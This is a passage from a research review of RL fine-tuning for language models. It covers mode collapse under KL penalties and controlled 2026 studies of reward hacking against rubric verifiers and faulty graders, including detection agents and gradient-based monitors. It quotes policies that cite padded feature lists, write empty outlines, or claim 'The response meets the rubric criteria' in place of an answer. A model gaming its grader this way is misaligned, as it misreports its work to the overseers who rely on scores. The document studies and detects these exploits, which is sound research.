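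When a rarer response scores higher, $\beta$ determines which response the trained policy prefers. In one of the paper's simulations, the reference model wrote a response scoring 0.75 about 6.7 times as often as one scoring 1.0. According to the formula, the two should be equally likely at $\beta=0.25/\log 6.7\approx0.13$, and the trained policy switched its preference between 0.15 and 0.10.

### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

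Korbak and colleagues argue that a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, prevents outputs from collapsing onto a single response. They derive the optimal policy $\pi^*$ under this penalty and interpret it as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the grader, where $r$ is the grader's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If rewards are finite, every response that the reference model could write keeps some probability. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would give all the probability to the top-scoring response.

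This is compatible with the warning from GX-Chen and colleagues because a probability can be above zero and still be too small to matter. At $\beta=0.01$, the lower-scoring of the two responses in the table has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws. The Bayesian interpretation helps explain why the chance is so small. Setting $\beta$ to 0.01 amounts to counting the grader's evidence 100 times, because $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $e^r$ raised to the power $1/\beta$. A stronger penalty would preserve more variety, but also more of the bad responses.

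Reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not reliably keep outputs varied either. The usual penalty is often called "mode-seeking" and the reversed one "mass-covering", but GX-Chen and colleagues show that these labels can mislead when a model is flexible enough to match its target. The reversed penalty has a different optimum, but that optimum can also be highly concentrated, and it keeps the reference model's imbalance between equally scored responses.

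Some developers now use no penalty at all. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on training language models, gives GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models as examples. In TMax, a recipe he helped to develop for agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set $\beta$ to zero. (He discusses this alongside numerical instability, so "collapse" may refer to failed training and not to a loss of variety.)

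### More collapse than the formula predicts

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. A program gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. According to the formula, the model should have kept producing the two numbers in their original ratio. Instead, it ended up producing only one number in all but one of the ordinary runs, which covered several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds. That number was usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

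The optimum cannot explain this result, but the route that training takes towards it might. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified policy that has one adjustable number $z_i$ for each outcome and gives the outcome a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{z_i}$. If training follows the gradient of the average reward $\bar r$, then $z_i$ changes at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$. Subtracting the rates for two outcomes gives

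$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i(r_i-\bar r)-p_j(r_j-\bar r).$$

Training reinforces likely outputs more often because the policy produces them more often. Suppose a model answers "1" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and something malformed the rest of the time, and that both numbers earn a reward of 1 while malformed answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, and both correct answers beat it by 0.2, but the push towards "1" is $0.6\times0.2=0.12$, while the push towards "2" is only $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. By the time malformed answers have fallen to 0.5%, the ratio of "1"s to "2"s has grown from 3:1 to about 14:1.

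The growth is slower than the exponential growth Sinha and colleagues describe, because the push weakens as the average reward approaches the maximum. In this example, it takes about 50 times as long to reach 100 to 1 as to reach 14 to 1. A KL penalty replaces $r_i$ in the equation with $r_i-\beta\log(p_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i})$, and the drift then stops at $\pi^*$, although Sinha and colleagues maintain that a penalty only opposes the collapse. The runs that collapsed despite a penalty probably did so because a weak penalty corrects the imbalance slowly. Chance may also have contributed, since a policy that stops producing 2s for a while gets no reward for them.

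In a test on a grid, Sinha and colleagues gave two destinations the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. Ordinary training reached both early on, yet nearly all its final attempts went to the destination with 35 paths. Insufficient exploration, a common explanation for collapse, therefore does not fit this case.

### Two ways to adjust the reward

The remedy proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues raises the reward of good but unlikely responses. It sets a threshold for a good score and picks an anchor $z$, the good response that the reference model is most likely to write. Every response $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

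$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the formula for $\pi^*$, the second term exactly cancels the reference model's imbalance, so all good responses become equally likely. With $\beta=0.1$, a response 80 times less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.44. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with this adjustment produced the two numbers about equally often.

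The results on open-ended chat prompts are less clear. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B against a Skywork reward model and counted distinct kinds of answer. The average was 4.0 before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary training, and 4.1 and 4.6 after training with two versions of the adjustment. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so there was little sign of collapse for the adjustment to fix. An embedding-based measure of diversity fell from 0.22 to 0.19 after ordinary training, and about as far with the adjustment. The clearest benefit was in quality, as the adjusted policies scored higher on a second reward model that was not used in training.

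The bonus is largest for the least likely responses above the threshold, which could be dangerous if the grader is flawed. In the earlier example with three answers, the grader gave its highest score to C, the worst answer, which the model wrote only 2% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimum under the ordinary penalty would give C a probability of 4% and raise average true quality from 0.74 to 0.82. With the adjustment and a threshold of 0.6, C would reach 45% and average true quality would fall to 0.64.

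Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the outcome's frequency among the responses sampled for that prompt. Suppose two solutions have equal rewards, and 8 of 16 samples reach the first while 1 reaches the second. Each sample's reward is multiplied by 2 for the first solution and by 16 for the second, so both solutions earn the same total. In the simplified model, this method has a stationary point at which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

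They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose questions have a known set of valid answers. The share of valid answers that the trained model found rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% for Boolean programs. Their largest gain was on a molecule-design task, where the standard method found 1 qualifying molecule and theirs found 1,478. This result is harder to trust because GX-Chen and colleagues report that the standard method found 5,433 on a task with the same name and threshold, though the two studies may have used different settings.

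Making probability proportional to reward can also favour poor answers when there are many of them. If one excellent answer scores 1 and 1,000 poor answers score 0.1 each, the excellent answer gets only 1% of the probability. The method also depends on recognising when two responses represent the same outcome, which is easy for integers but hard for essays.

### When every correct response scores 1

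Exact checks in subjects like mathematics often give a reward of 1 or 0, so correct responses have no small score gaps between them for a weak penalty to magnify. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that without a penalty, any mixture of correct responses earns the maximum reward, even one that always repeats the same response. With a penalty, the optimum approaches the "filtered model" as the penalty's weight $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. The filtered model is the reference model with the wrong responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. If 35% of the original responses were correct, each correct response becomes about 2.9 times as likely, and the correct responses keep the same proportions relative to each other.

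A real model may be unable to represent that target. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, which is true of nine of the 27. The policy in his experiment chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot check whether the last matches the first. He computed every gradient exactly, which rules out sampling noise.

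| $\beta$ | Result after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% of outputs are 000, and the rest are spread widely |
| 0.2 | 63% are 000, 20% are 111 and 14% are 222 |
| 0.1 | 97% are 000 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% are 000 |

This mismatch between the policy and its target explains only part of the collapse, although Dymetman attributes the collapse to it. To always be correct, the policy must pair each middle symbol with just one outer symbol, which limits it to three sequences. A mixture of 000, 111 and 222 would be fully correct and closer to the reference model than 000 alone, so it would score better on the objective. The policy's limits therefore explain the drop from nine correct sequences to three, but the drop from three to one must come from training getting stuck on a worse solution. Dymetman reports the same problem with a policy that could represent the filtered model perfectly. Starting from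 a solution trained with a stronger penalty made that collapse much less severe.

### What a taste for familiar text adds

So far the grader has been accurate or the reward has come from an exact check. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that typicality bias in human preference data adds to the problem. They model people's preference for familiar text as

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),$$

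where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and the reference model's probability serves as a measure of familiarity. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

An unbiased grader would not change the relative probabilities that the reference model gives to equally good responses. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which exaggerates the differences between those probabilities. Suppose three equally good metaphors have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 2, and squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives 66%, 24% and 11%. With $\beta=0.01$, $\gamma$ is 11 and the first metaphor's probability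 rises to 99.6%.

The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more predictable response tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 and 0.65 under two different base models. A response one standard deviation more predictable than the other in its pair had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

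Responses matched on correctness can still differ in other ways that matter. A clearly written response may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case part of $\alpha$ reflects real quality. The researchers also checked four other preference datasets, one labelled by GPT-4 rather than people. Across five base models, the preferred response was more predictable 52% to 62% of the time. Those comparisons did not control for correctness, and with 2,500 pairs per dataset, the lowest figures are close to chance.

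The estimates also cannot be used directly in the formula for $\gamma$, because they measure the effect of the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, 0.57 times the average equals 0.0057 times the total. With $\beta=0.1$, that makes $\gamma$ about 1.06, not 6.7. For responses of that length, $\gamma$ would be 6.7 only if $\beta$ were 0.001. The bias could still matter for long responses, because even a small increase in the exponent has a large effect on the very small probabilities of whole texts.

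A reward model that reproduces people's preference for familiar outputs can predict their ratings accurately, but it has learned an error from its labels if it is meant to measure usefulness regardless of familiarity.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with their probabilities, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request did. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for a list of answers worked about as well. With up to 50 answers to simple questions, Llama 8B covered 89% of the possible answers with a plain list and 90% with probabilities added. GPT-4o covered 90% with a plain list and 84% with probabilities. These tests do not show that typicality bias caused the usual repetition.

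### Models that vary too much

A trained model's responses can also vary too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the probability that two of a model's responses match by the probability that two people's responses match. If people split evenly on a survey question, two of them agree half the time. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so the ratio is 1.64. If people split 90 to 10 and the model splits evenly, the ratio is 0.61 and the model is too diverse.

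The researchers tested four models already trained to follow instructions. On three opinion surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. For programming problems, the researchers measured similarity of structure instead of exact matches. Both Gemma models were too uniform there, but both Qwen models varied more than people did. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may come from mistakes, since the human programs had all passed the problems' tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

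Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, moved the median ratios towards 1 from both above and below. Beyond about 3,000 survey examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. The model that started closest to it reached a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$, where $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ is the model's. A divergence of 0.01 nats therefore limits the gap to 10 percentage points. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning does not guarantee such a limit, because it keeps the policy close to the reference model and not to people.

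### Which cause each experiment isolates

| Experiment | What the design rules out | What remains as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing 1 or 2 (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Grader error and score gaps between correct answers | An initial preference that training amplifies |
| 35 paths against 7 (Sinha and colleagues) | Unequal rewards and failure to find both outcomes | One outcome being easier to reach |
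| Three-symbol sequences (Dymetman) | Grader error and sampling noise | Limits of the policy, and training that gets stuck |
| Chat prompts (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Little, because the score gaps and the grader's biases are unknown | Several possible causes together |
| HelpSteer pairs (Zhang and colleagues) | Any effect of training a policy | People's taste for familiar text, or quality that the correctness ratings missed |
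| Surveys and programs (Skobelev and colleagues) | Any grader during the fine-tuning | The starting model and the amount of example data |

Only the experiment on chat prompts trained a policy against a learned grader of text, and it did not vary how much the grader rewarded familiar text. A direct test would train two policies from the same reference model with the same $\beta$, one on a reward model's ordinary scores and the other on those scores minus an estimate of $\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. If typicality bias is a major cause of collapse, the second policy should keep noticeably more variety among responses that people consider equally good.

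## What have controlled training runs shown about exploitation and its warning signs?

A rising score during training can come from better answers, exploitation of the grader, or both. Telling these apart requires a second measure of quality that does not influence training. Four studies from 2026 trained language models and checked the results against such a measure. Three used rubric verifiers, and the fourth used a task so restricted that a program could calculate the true reward exactly.

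### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that a verifier credited to the answer.

In each subject, medicine and science, the researchers trained one policy with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping all other settings the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts had no effect on training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92% in both subjects.

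The exploitation rate is the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects. The researchers tested the policy every 25 training steps. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, let $N=1$ if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not at the previous test, and let $J=1$ if all three panel judges reject it. With $w$ as the criterion's weight,

$$\text{ExploitationRate}(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k}w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}\,J^{(t)}_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k}w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}}.$$

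If a policy gains credit for criteria with weights of 10, 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects the ones worth 5 and 3, the rate is 8/20, or 40%.

Under the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In both subjects, the verifier's score climbed steeply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Under the strong verifier, the two scores stayed close together, and the exploitation rate was 15% to 21% in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. More capable policies were no less prone to exploitation. When trained on medicine with the weak verifier, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

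A ratio like this can rise without any increase in false credit. If a policy gains 61 genuine credits and 39 false ones early in training, the rate is 39%. If it later gains only 21 genuine credits but still 39 false ones, the rate is 65%. Some of the increase could therefore come from slower real progress, although Mahmoud and colleagues report that training also produced more false credits.

They call their rates lower bounds because a credit counts as false only if all three judges reject it, which makes them lower bounds relative to the panel but not necessarily relative to people. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical and science experts, the panel members scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100. The strong verifier scored 80, so some of its 15% to 28% rate of false credits is probably disagreement between equally good graders. The weak verifier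 scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A gap of about five points on finished answers was enough to separate a run in which exploitation grew from one in which it didn't.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. GPT-4.1, which was neither a verifier nor a panel member, graded the same 1,000 conversations each time.

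| Training step | HealthBench score, weak verifier | HealthBench score, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Under the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports 25%, but its figures give 19%). Exploitation wasted more than half of the training, but the final policy was still clearly better than the untrained model. There was only one run per verifier and subject, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the gap.

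### Three ways to earn false credit

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis for each of the 53,447 false credits, and the researchers grouped these diagnoses into three types. One rubric asks the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). A verifier could wrongly credit an answer in any of these ways:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0% of cases).** The answer compares plasma with red cells but never mentions hemodilution.
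- **Treating implied content as stated (34.6%).** The answer says that blood becomes thinner, and the verifier fills in the reason.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer discusses blood changes in pregnancy without making the required claim.

The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types hardly varied with the verifier, the subject or the stage of training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of rubric checking. But language models wrote the diagnoses and sorted them into the types, so some of the stability could come from how those models tend to classify.

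### A higher rubric score and a worse answer

A verifier can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong verifier, when the panel of three judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a 1-to-7 scale, they rated the trained model higher than the untrained one for completeness (5.63 against 4.56) but lower for factual correctness (4.00 against 4.85), conciseness (2.80 against 5.71) and overall quality (3.89 against 4.91).

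The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and only 9% penalised mistakes or unwanted content. Training raised the share of "include this" criteria that answers met from 28% to 43%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They contained more claims and therefore more false claims, though meeting more "include this" criteria was not associated with a higher proportion of false claims.

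The fault is in what the grader measures, as with the chatbot that refused everything. The strong verifier roughly halved the decline in overall quality in medicine and reduced it more in science. But the judges without rubrics still preferred the untrained model in all four runs.

The size of that preference depends partly on the prompt for judging without a rubric, which had the judges count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible for medical questions, but they penalize the same change that training had produced. On HealthBench's own questions, overall quality dropped by only 0.24 points, and the trained model scored much higher than the untrained one on the physicians' rubrics. No people compared the two models' answers, so it is uncertain which model patients or doctors would prefer.

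### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Asking three leading models to check every criterion throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics.

1. Show the policy the rubric along with the question, and sample 10 answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. For each answer, calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to it with the rubric in view ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$) and without the rubric ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$).
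3. Average the difference over all the answers:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{cond}}\right).$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. If the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric. $\Delta$ rises towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

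This works because even the untrained model could follow a rubric it was shown. The panel scored its medical answers 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Throughout the weak-verifier runs, answers written with the rubric stayed at least as good as they were before training, so any narrowing of the gap did not come from those answers getting worse.

The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs. This is partly because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so the turning points are better evidence. Under the weak verifier, the gap peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the verifier's own score was still rising. Under the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until near the end, so it produced no false alarm in either run.

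In the medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping when the gap peaked would have left the panel score at most 0.13% below the best possible. Stopping when the verifier's score peaked would have left it 0.45% to 1.81% below. The gap's peak was an accurate signal, but the benefit was small because the panel's score had fallen so little by the end. Developers also recognise a peak only after passing it, so they need to save earlier versions of the policy.

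The gap compares the policy with a version of itself that can see the rubric, so it cannot detect flaws in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept improving while answers became longer and, according to the judges without rubrics, worse.

### When a program can calculate the true reward

These results all depend on a panel that makes mistakes. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided that problem by choosing a task with an exact answer. They wrote sets of rules for allowing or blocking an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email. Each decision depends on up to ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains personal data. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

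The model saw the rules, the situation and the decision, and wrote a short explanation. The program then checked whether the explanation cited the features that mattered. It looked for minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that settle the decision whatever the others are, and from which nothing can be removed. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to such a reason. Recall $R$ is the share of one reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. Apart from penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision, the true reward is

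$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An explanation that cites all three decisive features and five irrelevant ones has a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

The researchers then built seven degraded verifiers, each with one realistic fault, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The exact program scored every answer but affected training only in the control runs.

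They also audited the verifiers without using a trained model. They wrote test explanations of known quality, including accurate explanations, half-complete ones, ones padded with every feature, and ones citing only irrelevant features. They used these to calculate each verifier's selection error (how often it prefers the worse of two explanations), counting a tie as half an error. They also calculated the average difference between the verifier's score and the true score. A verifier is optimistic if this difference is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

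| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | Average difference | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact control | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the word "allowed" or "blocked" | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
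| Noisy | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses Claude Haiku to identify the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Every run started at a true reward of 0.731. Two figures in the last column are from two random seeds. The researchers ran a first audit, on one fixed set of rules, before any training. The audit figures in the table come from a later version of the audit, which used rules like those used in training. The researchers ran this version after these training runs but before trying to replicate them.

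The sufficiency verifier was the most clearly exploited. In the first of its two runs, its score ended at 0.940 while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite nearly every feature, because a long enough list always determines the decision. The average number of citations rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations used slightly fewer words, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the extra citations.

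Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as how far a run falls below the control runs' average of 0.871. Damage in the first sufficiency run was 0.204, of which only 0.064 was a decline from the starting point. The rest was improvement that the policy would have made with an accurate verifier.

The outcome-only verifier failed in another way, by giving almost every explanation full marks for containing the right word. The training method learns from score differences between answers to the same prompt, so it had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Saturation like this is easy to monitor but ambiguous, because it can also mean that the model has mastered the task. In training on rules adapted from real software, even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, because the untrained model already did well.

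### Can an audit predict the damage?

On the original runs, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the fraction of training steps with any differences in score to learn from. The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. They conclude that optimistic errors do more than twice as much damage for the same amount of misleading signal, because they reward a bad habit that the policy can learn, while pessimistic errors mostly waste good answers.

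That difference depends heavily on $u$. The sufficiency and noisy verifiers had similar selection errors (0.209 and 0.192) and did similar average damage (0.218 and 0.208). The optimistic one looks worse per unit only because the policy learned nothing from about 40% of its steps. These runs give developers little reason to prefer the pessimistic verifier.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm. At the start of training, it scored the policy's explanations at 0.884 when their true average was 0.731, which led the researchers to expect exploitation. But the audit showed that it ranked explanations fairly well, and the policy finished at 0.865, level with the controls. A judge can score everything too generously and still provide a useful training signal, because the method depends on comparisons. However, this was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features an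 explanation cited. The exact program handled the rest of the scoring, so the result is weak evidence about judges that have to assess overall quality.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with different software, varying the base model, the amount of initial training, the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision. The sufficiency verifier overestimated true reward in every configuration. It also did some damage in all ten replication runs, and in seven of them the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, far below the original 0.218. In the first replication, the formula predicted damage of 0.311, but the observed damage was 0.084.

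They tested several explanations for the discrepancy, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, but none accounted for it. Exploitation did seem more likely when the starting model was better trained. With Phi-3.5-mini, the damage was 0.017 (standard error 0.039) originally and 0.087 (standard error 0.031) after longer initial training, but this difference could easily be chance.

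The noisy verifier did 0.012 to 0.018 of damage in its replications, much less than the sufficiency verifier's 0.083 to 0.093 in comparable runs. So the replications support the warning about optimistic verifiers better than the original runs do. An audit can identify a verifier that is likely to teach a bad habit, but it cannot yet predict how much damage the habit will do.

True reward can also fall without exploitation. It collapsed to 0.401 in one run that used the exact reward, under an earlier training setup that did not limit the size of each update. The exact reward has no errors to exploit, so the training method must have caused the collapse.

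### Planting a bias and dating its discovery

To test a detector, researchers need to know when exploitation began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore built a known flaw into the reward. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's ordinary score whenever an answer has a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a friendly closing, a fixed three-part format and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

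The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were the friendly closing on the instruction dataset and the fixed format on health questions, perhaps because answers with these features were too rare for training to reinforce. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for certain words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

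The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the bonus had raised the average score by a set amount and a set share of the top-scoring answers had the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common date. The dates ranged from step 68 to step 478. For the gradual spread of the three-part format, different thresholds gave dates from step 301 to step 443, so an exact date can suggest more precision than there is.

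Features that already tended to accompany good answers spread sooner. Within each dataset, exploitation of the three features began in exactly the order of how strongly each was associated with success early in training. If the order were random, this would happen on both datasets one time in 36. The feature that began earliest on each dataset was slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful answers, and its exploitation began after step 450 on both datasets. A plausible reason is that training reinforces whatever successful answers contain, including harmless habits that a biased judge can then reward.

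### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model with tools for searching training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not to the size of the bonus or which answers received it. The agent compares early and late answers and proposes a shortcut that might explain the rising score. It then writes code to count how often the shortcut appears and searches for the training step at which it began to spread.

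The agent flagged all six exploited runs. Its dates were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them from the gradual three-part format. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also flagged all six with each of the four language models the researchers tried, but its total errors were larger, at 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor that read 16 evenly spaced samples of the policy's reasoning and answers, one step at a time, flagged only three runs, and giving it the scores as well did not help.

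The specialised agent was better at identifying when exploitation occurred, and agents that could compare different stages of training were better at finding it. But six cases is a small sample, and a detector that catches 61% of cases would catch all six 5% of the time. The researchers scored the detectors only on runs with exploitation, so we don't know how often they would raise a false alarm about a healthy run. The agent also read complete logs after training had finished. It could in principle work on a partial log, but a shortcut is easier to recognise once it is widespread.

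The agent did not always identify the cause when it got the date right. In the health run with self-praise, one version's date was off by only one step, but it attributed the rising score to a formatting template, which would have led a developer to fix the wrong thing. The planted features were also simple and came one at a time, whereas a real judge may have several overlapping biases.

### Answers that praise themselves

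Self-praise can also develop without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning on science questions. Both used a larger "teacher" model that could see the rubric. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy imitated complete answers the teacher wrote to maximise the rubric score. In on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Both policies then underwent reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the rubric verifier.

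After 600 steps, the fine-tuned policy often described a good answer instead of giving one. When asked to derive a physics formula, it wrote that the derivation was complete, factual and clearly labelled, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The verifier gave this response the maximum score, but gave only 0.648 to the distilled policy, which wrote out actual formulas for the same question.

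A search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the fine-tuned policy's answers and 1.7% of the distilled policy's. The researchers had the same verifier regrade the flagged answers and told it to quote supporting text and give no credit for mere claims of correctness. A further check removed credit where the quotation was missing or only a heading.

| Policy | Original score | Score after regrading |
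|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Scores for flagged answers from the fine-tuned policy fell by an average of 0.57. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions rather than the check on quotations. So the verifier could recognise empty claims when instructed to look for them, but its original instructions did not include that task.

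The distilled policy's steady score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers regraded only the flagged answers and more than 98% of its answers automatically kept their original scores. The table does not show whether the stricter instructions would also mark down honest answers. The distilled policies led by much less in a separate comparison on held-out questions, where GPT-4o-mini applied similar instructions to every answer. They scored 0.735 against 0.682 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 against 0.815 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Those policies may have come from different points in training.

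When the researchers no longer told the teacher to maximise the score, the fine-tuned policy switched to another shortcut, writing outlines that told the reader to "discuss" one thing and "provide" another. The verifier often gave credit as if the content were there. A new rule that looked for such instructions flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading reduced the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. A list of self-praising phrases is not designed to catch outlines, so this kind of check needs a new rule after each new exploit appears.

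### Signals inside the model

Exploitation may be visible in the text of answers only after it has become common. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) instead groups answers by their gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would have to change to make each answer more likely. The method worked well early in training, when two monitors used for comparison reached F1 scores of at most 53% and 43%. It became less accurate once more than 90% of answers exploited the reward, because the grouping method tends to form groups of similar size.

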